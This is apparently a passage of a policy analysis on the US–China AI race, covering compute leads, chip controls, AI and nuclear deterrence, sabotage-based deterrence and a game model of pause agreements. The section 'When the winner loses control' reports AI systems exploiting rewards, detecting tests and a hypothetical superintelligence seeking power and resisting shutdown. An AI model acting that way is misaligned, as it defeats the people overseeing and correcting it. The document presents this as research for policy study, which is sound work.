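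Several of the people with the most detailed knowledge of the lead also have a financial or policy interest in it. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese laboratories, argues in its paper *2028* that the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if it closed the ways around its controls and stopped distillation. If those ways around the controls stay open, it expects Chinese companies to stay close behind.

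The Institute for Progress's figures make the lower end of Anthropic's range plausible, since they imply that the present difference in compute would give a lead of about 13 months without distillation. If each doubling of the compute ratio adds a little over three months, reaching the upper end of 24 months would require the leader to have about 170 times as much compute as the follower, compared with 16 times now. Cutting off the follower's rented and smuggled chips would raise the ratio, but probably not tenfold. A 24-month lead would also be very noticeable, since at the present rate of progress it would equal 28 points on Epoch's index, more than the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

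The heads of Chinese AI laboratories have been surprisingly pessimistic about catching up. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Tang Jie, a founder of Zhipu, said that the gap with the United States might be widening. Lin Junyang, who then led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American ones in the next three to five years at 20% or less. Laboratory heads know their shortage of chips better than outsiders do, but they also have reason to complain about it, since the Chinese government can give them more. Still, 20% is not negligible, and Lin would not have put the chance that high if he believed the American lead was permanent.

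The same companies make different claims when they are promoting a product. In August, Zhipu said its new GLM-5.3 had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cybersecurity test, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). Tom's Hardware reported that Epoch later put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5.

Nvidia wants to sell chips in China, so its interest is opposed to Anthropic's. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it would be "a horrible outcome" for the United States if DeepSeek's models ran best on Huawei's chips. He argued that China could catch up even with inferior chips because it has plentiful energy and many researchers (Feng, in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang warns Huawei chips for DeepSeek AI models would be 'horrible' for US*).

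### What China has more of

Huang's point about energy is the most common argument that the lead will not last. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, and a country with cheap power can use less efficient chips. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, replies that almost two-thirds of Chinese electricity goes to industry and that power is no use to a data centre without chips. That seems right for now, since China is short of chips. China's electricity advantage would matter much more if Huawei solved its memory problem, or if American companies had more chips than they could power.

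The return of researchers to China is a weaker argument that the American lead is shrinking. Moonshot's founder came back from America, but of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025, according to research that Qian cites. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff.

China is in a stronger position in industry. It installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots, so it has more places to use AI in factories. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) argues that a protected home market and vast production capacity let Chinese companies cut costs and pay for research, and that the United States can match this only with its allies. Chinese models are also spreading abroad. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American businesses use them widely because they are cheap,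 easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best models.

China's AI companies have not earned much so far. Epoch estimates that the six leading ones earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, and Bloomberg Intelligence thinks the Chinese industry could remain unprofitable until 2030 because of a domestic price war. China may benefit greatly from using cheap AI in its factories even if its AI companies do not earn enough to buy the compute needed to compete at the frontier. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) treats the competition as one between whole economic systems, in which low-cost models are a strength, as is the American lead at the frontier. On that view, the number of months by which China lags matters less, whether it grows or shrinks.

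Forecasts for Chinese chips differ mostly over memory. Futurum Group expects China to stop depending on foreign suppliers for AI processors by 2027 or 2028 and for advanced memory by 2028, while Epoch does not expect Huawei to catch up with Nvidia by 2030. These forecasts are partly compatible, because a country could make all its own chips and still make far fewer than its rival. Until China can supply itself, it remains vulnerable, and Epoch estimates that it is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States.

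China could also put its compute into one project, as the Soviet Union did with its physicists and uranium. China has about a seventh as much AI compute as the United States, but several rival companies share the American total, and Epoch AI points out that the leading laboratories use only part of the world's supply. A project with all of China's chips would have more compute than any American laboratory with less than about a seventh of the American total.

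China could not merge all its AI compute into one project without shutting down every other AI service in the country. The chips are also scattered over many sites, and those from Huawei and Nvidia need different software. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A partial merger would still help. If it reduced the American laboratories' compute advantage from 16 times to the national ratio of about seven, the lead expected from compute alone would fall from 13 months to about nine. The United States could respond by merging its own laboratories' compute, which would again give it the larger project.

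## Could a leader use AI to hold its rivals down, and how might they respond?

A leader only a few months ahead in AI could make its lead permanent by stopping its rivals from catching up. The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly this way in the 1940s, when no rival could retaliate with nuclear weapons. An AI leader's most important rivals already have nuclear weapons and can destroy its cities, so much depends on whether AI could take that ability away.

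### Could AI cancel a nuclear deterrent?

*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib 2025) asks whether AGI would break nuclear deterrence. To retaliate against a nuclear attack, a country needs weapons that survive it, commanders who can still give the order, and missiles that get through. People who think AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent expect it to take away at least one of these.

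AI might find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, allowing the leader to destroy them all at once. It might also help to design a missile defence that stops every missile. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) traces some of these worries to Leopold Aschenbrenner and to *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology founder Alexandr Wang.

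A cyberattack could instead leave the weapons intact but cut them off from their commanders. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes a possible "wonder weapon" that overrides cyber defences, disables an enemy's command systems and outperforms anything the enemy has. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that autonomous drones might very quickly knock out command posts and even nuclear weapons.

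In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that a leader would find it extremely hard to escape the threat of retaliation, even with superintelligent AI. He suggests that a country could protect its command system from hackers by disconnecting it from outside networks. If the leader had a perfect missile defence, the follower could deliver its bombs another way, for example by smuggling small ones into the leader's cities in advance. Fearon has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's officers and leaders, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the top five problems in such a world.

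He also argues that AI could not make planners confident in a first strike. No AI can predict a choice that a general makes by tossing a coin in private. A first strike also happens only once, so nobody can test it. Air traffic control is also very complex, but its operators learn from every flight. Strike planners would have only models and simulations, and would find it very hard to tell whether an AI's forecasts were better than their own or badly misleading.

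Such an attack would have to be almost perfect. To have a 99% chance of destroying all of a rival's 300 warheads, the attacker needs a success rate of about 99.997% against each, if the outcomes are independent. Engineers who wanted to be 95% confident of that rate would need about 90,000 trials in a row without a failure.

A cyberattack on the command system is the more worrying method because the outcomes for individual missiles would not be independent. It might disable every missile at once or none of them. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, doubt that it would work, because many Chinese nuclear systems, like American and Russian ones, are not networked, so hackers could not easily disrupt them.

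Fearon says his arguments do not depend much on how soon AGI arrives. They seem to depend more on how quickly it improves after that, because many of the countermeasures he describes take time. A follower could disperse its missiles and build more submarines over several years as the leader got better at tracking them. If the leader's AI made the same progress in a few months, the follower might not react in time, although the leader still could not test its attack.

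Fearon doubts the value of trying to define a superintelligence that nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of and still be likely. People could hardly have imagined viruses before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real risk. They say that people speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a deterrent are like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Their argument is a good reason to be less sure that deterrents will survive, but it does not show that they will fail. Fearon also points out that if people can credit AI with any ability they imagine, no policy can protect against it. Racing to get it first would also make little sense, since nobody could trust even their own government with so much power.

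Even a secure deterrent protects only what a country would risk nuclear war to defend. Fearon is thinking of invasion and of blackmail over vital interests. A leader could outgrow its rival economically, refuse to sell it chips or quietly sabotage its data centres without giving the rival a good enough reason to use nuclear weapons.

### How large a lead would it take?

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could be decisive during an intelligence explosion. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a decisive strategic advantage may depend on the size of the lead. A country with AI at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29, so a follower could stay safe without catching up. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, people who favour racing seem to imagine instead that AI will reach some level that gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage over anyone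 even one level behind.

Research by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier technologies that spread through the whole economy suggests that AI advances are unlikely to turn quickly into military dominance. Comparatively slow progress in robotics may also limit how fast a leader can make drones and other weapons. A leader six months ahead would have to design, build and deploy its new weapons within those six months, unless the gap was growing.

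The leader would also have to keep its models secret. Security researchers use a five-level scale, and the highest level can withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced government. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies generally rank at level two or three, and that a few months of quick fixes would be very unlikely to get them to level four or five. At their present level, companies cannot stop a well-resourced government from stealing their models.

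The law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that no lead will last unless the leader uses it to disable its rival permanently. The leader could conquer the rival. It could eliminate the rival's ability to do AI research, which would require widespread destruction and then continual monitoring. Or it could threaten annihilation credibly enough to keep the rival subordinate for good. They conclude that "winning the race" in any lasting sense means a war of domination, and that politicians who want that should say so openly.

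Their argument depends on AI knowledge continuing to leak. They accept that leads in stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography have lasted for decades because they rest on factories, huge investments and manufacturing know-how that is hard to write down. If an AI lead came to depend mainly on chips, it would be more like these and might last a long time without a war.

Fearon thinks the size of the lead hardly matters as long as the follower can still destroy some of the leader's cities. He therefore sees no reason to panic about who gets to AGI first.

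### Why a follower might act early

A follower that expects to be weaker later has the usual motive for preventive war, even if it isn't sure that a point of no return is near. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider preventive war particularly plausible when a leader can't credibly promise not to abuse its advantage. Nobody could hold the leader to that promise once its lead was final.

The follower acts on what it believes, which may be wrong. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the AI policy think tank IAPS expects China to follow American progress closely, because Chinese spies are capable and American companies probably can't keep them out. China's fears would then stay fairly close to the facts. But IAPS notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. A government that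 shared this view might see no reason to act until very late.

Rendall and colleagues give other reasons to doubt that AI will cause a preventive war. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and politicians may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not destroy the rival's AI programme. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if it could see that a rival's AI was going through an intelligence explosion. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, and its disputed status could already lead to a war between the United States and China.

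In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider three scenarios and conclude that war is unlikely. They think a country is more likely to start a war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. One likely reason is that a country with AGI would know what it stood to lose and might have better weapons, while a follower would have to go to war based on a forecast. If Burdette and Demelash are right, followers have as much to fear from a preventive war as leaders do.

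A follower can also change how it handles its nuclear weapons. If it thinks AI can find its missiles, it may prepare to launch them at the first warning of an attack, even though the warning could be false. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say the mere impression that a rival can track a country's weapons might undermine deterrence. Rendall and colleagues worry that a weaker country might let AI decide when to launch, and they cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. Several governments have given assurances that seem to rule this out, but a government that expected to lose its deterrent might not keep to them.

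AI also makes the balance of power harder to judge, because governments can't count AI capability the way they count planes and missiles, and existing tests measure it imprecisely. One side might enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already broken into its systems, so both might expect to win.

These dangers reduce the value of racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise the usual prisoner's dilemma by lowering each country's payoff from 2 to 1 when both race. They also lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner's advantage may be smaller than it hopes. A country now gets 3 whether or not it races if its rival holds back, but if its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The best choice depends on what each government expects the other to do, so a false belief that the other is racing can start a race.

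They did not think a race to AGI had begun in 2025. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and companies published the weights of many leading models. Rendall and colleagues reached a similar view in 2026. They noted that AI still lacks the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and that Washington had allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China. But they think China could feel forced to race if American leaders keep saying one is under way.

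### Deterring a rival by threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that rivals deter each other from building superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one country began a project that might let it dominate the others, its rivals would secretly sabotage the project, openly attack its computer systems or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Each government would expect this and hold back. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, the proposal also assumes that sabotage is much cheaper and less likely to fail than the alternatives, such as investing massively in winning the race.

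MAIM is harder to operate than nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is hard to miss, and the victim can retaliate afterwards. A government relying on MAIM would have to detect research in progress and stop it before it succeeded.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr criticised the proposal in 2025, and *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* restates their main objections. They argue that the threat is not credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about the other side's progress would probably be too unreliable to justify starting a war. There is also no obvious threshold at which to attack. A government that struck early might start a war over an ordinary commercial product, but if it waited for proof, its rival's AI might already be good enough to defend itself.

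Other critics doubt that the proposal would work as written. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described changes the proposal would need before it could meet the conditions for deterrence, and Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney wrote an essay titled *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think MAIM deserves further study but expect its effects to be temporary. Sabotage is easiest while the most advanced AI needs huge data centres. If better algorithms cut the number of chips needed for a given model by two-thirds every year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four, and would be much easier to hide.

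Sabotage could also stop working if AI companies get better at defending themselves, perhaps by using many AI systems to repair their software. Cyberattacks have rarely had a large effect, even in wars involving countries with leading cyber forces. If only missiles could stop a project, a government might fire them at a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a dangerous model there. Both sides also have to know about the threat and believe it, and there is always a chance that someone won't hear about it.

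On the other hand, MAIM might give researchers more time to make AI safe, and a race would also risk nuclear war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't say which of the two risks is greater.

Mueller has since helped develop an alternative. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should concentrate on avoiding disaster rather than on winning the race or slowing it down. The country would make its AI industry more resilient, prepare to counter whatever military uses rivals find for AI, and keep its future options open. A country that could withstand a rival's temporary lead would have less reason to attack before the rival gained it.

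### How long could an agreement to pause last?

Rivals could also agree to stop and check that the other side has stopped. This would be hard to verify from outside, because a data centre looks much the same whatever its computers are doing. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, suggests in the Perry World House volume that countries could reduce unexplained "dark compute" by accounting for how they use large blocks of computing power. A country that broke the rules could lose access to new chips, then face sanctions and, in extreme cases, military action. Brundage thinks such threats differ from a pre-emptive strike because they respond to a violation of agreed standards. Those standards would also provide the threshold that MAIM lacks.

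Gan calculates how long two rivals might keep to such an agreement. In the main example, the follower is six months behind when both countries stop improving their models for a planned 36 months. Both keep adding chips, doubling their compute every six months. The capability gap stays the same, but a country that cheats later has more chips to use. By Gan's follower equation, a follower that cheated at the start would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level, while one that cheated after two years would need 5.7 months. The leader has that long, called the response window, to discover the cheating and restart its own research.

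Gan then treats the pause as a game with four payoffs. Each country gets 2.5 if both keep to the agreement and 1.0 if both race. If one cheats and the other does not find out in time, the cheater gets 3.2 and the victim gets 0.6. If the victim finds out in time, it restarts, and both get 1.0.

Suppose inspectors discover cheating at an average rate of m times a month. The chance that they discover it within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw), so cheating does not pay if

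1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) + 3.2 × e^(−mw) ≤ 2.5

This simplifies to mw ≥ 0.383, so a shorter window requires more monitoring. Monitoring costs each country 27m, and the agreement is worth only 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept an m above 1.5/27, or about 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or about 6.9 months.

| Month of the pause | Compute (start = 1) | Response window | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring (racing = 1.0) |
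|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 12.0 months | 1.64 |
| 6 | 2 | 10.3 months | 1.49 |
| 12 | 4 | 8.6 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 8 | 7.1 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 16 | 5.7 months | 0.70 |

The window shrinks to 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth, and both countries would rather race. If monitoring cost half as much, a window of about 3.5 months would be enough, and cooperation could hold to month 31.8. By then, so little of the pause would remain that the leader would restart on schedule before a cheating country could catch up. The game does not cover anything later, so month 31.8 does not mark a breakdown in cooperation.

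These dates depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan chose the monitoring cost and the values behind the payoffs, and says no evidence guides the choice of how much countries value survival and control. The 12-month catch-up time comes from forecasters' judgment. Changing a single assumption can move the date a long way.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
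|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race, not half | 10.8 |
| The follower has the leader's compute and copies nothing | Never holds |
| Both do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |

The payoffs are also based on a lower risk of catastrophe than Gan's own scenario, in which a full-speed race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. At 80%, a leader that discovered cheating would at first rather stay paused than join the race, so its threat to restart would not deter cheating. Cooperation could begin only after about six months of safety research and would last until month 10.4. If the risk were much lower, cooperation would be worth less and would end almost immediately.

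Even while the agreement holds, cheating would usually succeed, because the monitoring in the example gives inspectors only a 32% chance of discovering it in time. That is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average. But a government that wanted to keep its rival's chance of success below 10% would need six times as much monitoring, which would cost more than three times what the government gains from the agreement. The example also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm. Both countries racing remains a stable outcome throughout, so the game shows only that cooperation is possible.

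Gan assumes that a leader loses its strategic position once a cheating follower overtakes it. In the simulation, however, a leader that observes the whole pause still reaches the final milestone, AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, before a follower that cheated from the start. The calculated dates therefore apply only if the follower could do something decisive with a temporary lead. That is doubtful if Fearon is right about nuclear deterrence, so a pause might last longer than the example suggests.

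The AI Futures Project's Plan A proposes a much longer pause. The United States and China would reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. This five-year pause is more than three times as long as cooperation holds in Gan's main example. But the window in Gan's model shrinks only because compute keeps growing. Inspectors would already be counting chips under Plan A, and if the two countries also agreed not to add any, the window would stay at 12 months.

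### When the winner loses control

Plans to win a race assume that whoever builds the most powerful AI will control it. Rendall and colleagues think racing makes that control less likely. They describe three risks for the United States: China might overtake it, the race might cause a war, and AI might escape human control, in which case neither country would win.

The third risk comes from how developers train AI. They reward behaviour that seems to match what they want, and a capable system may find unintended ways to earn the reward. Developers also learn little from training about why a system behaves as it does, so the system may behave differently in use. Rendall and colleagues cite systems that knowingly broke rules to get a reward, and others that could tell when they were being tested. They argue that a superintelligent system might seek power and prevent people from switching it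 off, because both would help it achieve almost any goal.

Researchers disagree about how likely AI is to seek power. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, 40% saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, though it might not be superintelligent. Current systems provide some evidence of power-seeking, but researchers can't tell from them what a system far more capable than people would do.

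A race would leave less time and money for safety research. It would also encourage secrecy and make it harder for the two countries to work together. The least cautious developer might win. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if they thought the alternative was falling behind.

Aschenbrenner uses the same danger as an argument for racing. He writes that a leader with a comfortable margin can use part of it to make its AI safe and then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that this plan assumes both that China would not start a preventive war first and that the American government would treat safety as an important goal. The plan is also difficult because a government that believes a few months will decide who dominates the world will be reluctant to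 give any of them up.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argue that an intelligence explosion gives a country a decisive strategic advantage only if the country stays in control of its AI, which is harder when AI improves very quickly. A faster explosion might put the leading AI further ahead, but it would also make it less likely that any government could use it.

A leader has a reason to share what it learns about safety, since no country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Rendall and colleagues think joint research on AI safety might succeed even if other agreements fail, and suggest bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums as a first step.

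## Which parts of the nuclear comparison hold for AI?

Writers on AI have borrowed many ideas from nuclear history, including permissive action links. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on that history. Many of them use the comparison as a warning about what would fail or as a source of vocabulary, and neither use requires AI to resemble nuclear weapons. Using it to predict how long a lead in AI will last does require a resemblance, because whatever ended the American nuclear monopoly must also be present in AI.

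### Opposite lessons from the same history

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, wants the United States to repeat its 1945 success with the atomic bomb, this time with artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) calls for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The government would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Defense Department would give the project national priority through a "DX" rating. The commission describes AGI as at least equal to people at all mental work, but it also says AGI would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to what others call superintelligence.

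The Manhattan Project is a better model for gaining a technological lead than for keeping one. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) argues that the Soviet Union could not have built its bomb so quickly without an American project to steal from. It adds that better intelligence about Germany in 1942 might have reduced the need for the project, because Germany was not in fact racing the United States to build a bomb.

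Other writers cite the four-year monopoly as evidence that leads are short. The technology executive Alvin Graylin uses it to argue that rivals can and will copy AGI (*Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*). Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely if American ones achieve superintelligence. He says that unless the advantage is decisive immediately, the United States may not keep its monopoly, just as it could not keep the bomb to itself (quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*).

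The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States, but China did not test one until 1964, 19 years after the United States. The same history can therefore support a much longer estimate for a different follower. Estimates of China's current lag in AI also differ. Graylin puts it at two to three months, while CAISI estimated about eight months from its tests in April 2026.

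The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, has also published an opposing essay, *The Nuclear Fallacy* (2026), which rejects the idea that a race to AGI would settle into a stalemate like the Cold War. It claims that the winner's monopoly would last for "near infinity" and be fatal for the loser. Each country would therefore deploy an unsafe system to stop the other from deploying one first, a situation the essay calls the "suicide region". Tan's *The Suicide Region* makes a similar argument with a mathematical model of two countries that can each gain by moving first.

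### Feature by feature

The table compares the two technologies on the points that affect how long a lead lasts.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | AI | Effect on a lead in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | One successful test | Gradual improvement | The leader can't win outright, and the follower can't draw level in a day |
| Detection | A test spreads radioactive debris | A training run leaves no such trace | Neither side knows the true gap |
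| Scarce input | Uranium, which many countries have | Advanced chips, which few companies can make | Denial can last longer but leaks |
| Copying | A stolen design still needs factories | Copied weights run on suitable chips | Shorter |
| Developers | Governments | Mostly companies | Shorter through sales, longer through income |
| Uses | Mainly one weapon | Most of the economy | Harder to hold a rival back |
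| Sufficiency | A few surviving weapons can deter | Disputed | Depends on the use |

A country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, and even a crude one changes how other countries treat it. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) instead compare AI with engines and aircraft carriers, whose value depends on how good they are. No single Chinese model could end an American lead in AI the way one Soviet test ended the American nuclear monopoly. Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence might give its first owner a lasting advantage, though they call the idea ambiguous and unproven.

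The bomb's sudden arrival also helped the follower, since Stalin made the Soviet bomb project the state's highest priority two weeks after Hiroshima. In his Modern War Institute essay, Iskander Rehman expects that people may recognise superintelligence only gradually. A follower might then mobilise too late. But a public American crash programme would give it plenty of warning.

An AI training run is harder to detect than a nuclear test. After the Soviet test in 1949, American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters, though some senior American officials still refused to believe that the Soviet Union had a bomb. Nobody can collect evidence of a training run this way. Sarah Kreps writes in the Perry World House volume that developers can also copy or hide their code, or show only part of it.

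The difference is smaller than it first appears, because American intelligence did not know how close the Soviet Union was to a bomb until it tested one. Rival governments can also test any AI model that a company has released, as CAISI does with Chinese models. Mauricio Baker, whose research Hatz reviews, thinks checking an AI agreement could be about as manageable as checking nuclear agreements if inspectors concentrated on chips.

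Kreps thinks that uncertainty about rivals' progress is more dangerous than AGI itself, and that fast, visible progress would be safer than slow, secret progress. Miles Brundage replies in the same volume that speed makes developers cut corners on safety. Kreps acknowledges that a country has little reason to be open if it thinks secrecy will help it win.

Klyman and Piliero (2024) write in *AI and the A-bomb* that AI and nuclear weapons both need a limited physical input, although they think the differences between the two technologies matter more. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* urges the United States to treat AI chips "more like uranium". Horowitz and Kahn doubt that governments can control chips well enough, because smugglers move them, China may learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs.

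Chips are in some ways easier to keep from a rival than uranium was. Groves bought nearly all the known uranium, but Soviet prospectors found more. China has to build an industry to make advanced chips, which the Soviet Union did badly. A country also has to keep buying newer chips to stay at the frontier, while a bomb needs its uranium or plutonium only once.

Denying a follower chips does not keep it below any fixed level of AI ability for long. Suppose better algorithms cut the computing power needed to reach a given level by two-thirds each year. A follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute could then match the leader's present level in about two and a half years without adding any chips. Chip controls would therefore only postpone the follower's reaching a particular dangerous ability. They would help much more in keeping the follower behind a leader that continued to improve.

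*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) treats nuclear governance as a model only for AI that is seriously dangerous, costly to acquire and dependent on physical assets that governments can monitor. An AI system that runs on a laptop would not meet the last two conditions, even if it were dangerous.

Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed bomb design, but the Soviets still needed reactors, plutonium and hundreds of thousands of workers to build the bomb. A copied AI model is already the finished product. Klyman and Piliero note that moving reactors, centrifuges and scientists across a border is fairly easy to notice, while almost nothing can stop an openly released model from spreading. Users can also cheaply remove its safeguards by training it a little further.

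Copying can help the leading country as well as the follower. Graylin reports that the American company Cursor claimed to have trained its own coding model, but that it turned out to be an adapted version of Kimi K2.5, made by the Chinese company Moonshot. Running a model also takes chips, so copying helps a country catch up in knowledge faster than in its use of AI.

Governments built the first nuclear bombs in secret, but companies develop most notable AI models. According to Klyman and Piliero, companies produced 51 such models in 2023 and governments produced two. Selling AI products helps rivals learn, but the revenue also pays for more chips. Bombs bring in no revenue, so the American nuclear lead could not finance itself as an AI lead might.

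A government could change this by taking control. Rehman notes that in a war with China, the United States could use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to compel AI companies to help. The commission's version of a Manhattan Project would leave the work with private companies, so it would probably resemble the original more in budget than in secrecy.

Nuclear technology has a fairly clear line between civilian and military uses. A power station can run without bomb-grade uranium, so the United States can supply reactor fuel to countries that agree not to enrich their own. AI has no such line, since a model that helps chemists find drugs might also help someone make a nerve agent. A leader that wants to deny its rival military AI therefore has to interfere with the rival's whole economy, which is harder and gives the rival a stronger reason to build substitutes.

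### Is any level of AI enough?

North Korea resists coercion even though the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times its economic resources, according to *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*. A small arsenal can deter a much larger and more advanced one because a few surviving bombs could destroy the attacker's cities.

For some uses, AI may also have a level of capability that is good enough. A model that can predict when an aircraft engine needs repair remains useful after a rival gets a better one. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that open models slightly behind the frontier might be adequate for most business uses and for core military ones such as logistics, maintenance and intelligence. If they are right, a follower could do without the best models in these areas and lose little.

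The American armed forces use models well behind the frontier. Graylin cites reports that they planned operations against Iran with a version of Claude that was 20 months old, because approving a model for classified work can take more than a year. A rival eight months behind the frontier would have had a better model in use if it deployed its best models within a year.

When two systems compete directly, only their relative quality counts. A network defence that was good enough last year may fail when the attacker's AI improves. The same is true of drones that fight other drones and companies that compete for the same customers. Klyman and Piliero say that AI differs from nuclear weapons partly because its advantages don't plateau. That seems right for direct contests but too broad for tasks such as maintenance, where further improvement eventually adds little value.

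Cyberattacks are harder to classify. A follower could threaten the leader's power grid, much as a surviving missile threatens a city, if its weaker AI could always find some flaw that the leader had missed. The threat would disappear if the leader's AI could find and repair nearly every flaw. Nobody knows which is more likely once AI is much more capable. A biological weapon would be closer to the nuclear case, because a working one would endanger even a country with better AI, unless that country could produce a vaccine in time.

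If Fearon is right about nuclear deterrence, second place in AI is less dangerous for a country with a secure nuclear arsenal than for one without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally. Sam Roggeveen of the Lowy Institute says the value of second place depends on the conflict. He thinks being first to the bomb clearly mattered during the Second World War, but is less sure that coming second, third or fourth mattered as much in the Cold War.

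The argument for a "suicide region" depends heavily on how bad second place would be. *The Nuclear Fallacy* says that the rational move is to ignore the risk of extinction, because everyone shares that risk but only the winner gets the prize. That would be right if a country's decision to race didn't change the risk. Suppose instead that a country values winning at 100, losing at −100 and extinction at −1,000, and that its rival will race whatever it does. If the rival raced alone, there would be a 20% chance of extinction, and otherwise the rival would win. If both raced, they would be equally likely to win.

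Holding back is then worth −280 to the country (an 80% chance of −100 and a 20% chance of −1,000). Racing is better only if it leaves the total risk of extinction below 28%. If second place were nearly as safe as first, so that winning was worth 10 and losing −10, racing would be better only if the total risk stayed below 20.8%. A government that thinks some level of AI is enough therefore has much less reason to accept extra danger. The essay is right that believing in a permanent monopoly encourages reckless racing, but this is not evidence that such a monopoly is possible.

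Sufficiency also affects whether rivals can make agreements, because rivals that don't know how much AI is enough can't easily tell when it would be safe to stop. One of the studies Hatz reviews argues that the superpowers could agree on a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons only after they had become vulnerable to each other. According to the study, a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the main powers share an idea of what a stable balance would look like.

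### The comparison with electricity

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding prefers to compare AI with technologies such as electricity. As Rehman summarises his view, technologies with broad uses take years or decades to spread, and a country's ability to adopt them widely often matters more than its ability to invent them. In an article with Lauren Kahn, the political scientist Michael Horowitz similarly treats AI as a general-purpose technology, one useful across most of the economy.

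Suppose the benefit a country gets from AI is the quality of its models multiplied by the share of its economy that uses them well. If the leader's models are 1.8 times as good as the follower's, but a fifth of the leader's economy uses AI well and half of the follower's does, the follower gets about 40% more benefit. This is a simplification, since some important tasks need the best model, but it shows how a country could lead in invention and still be behind economically.

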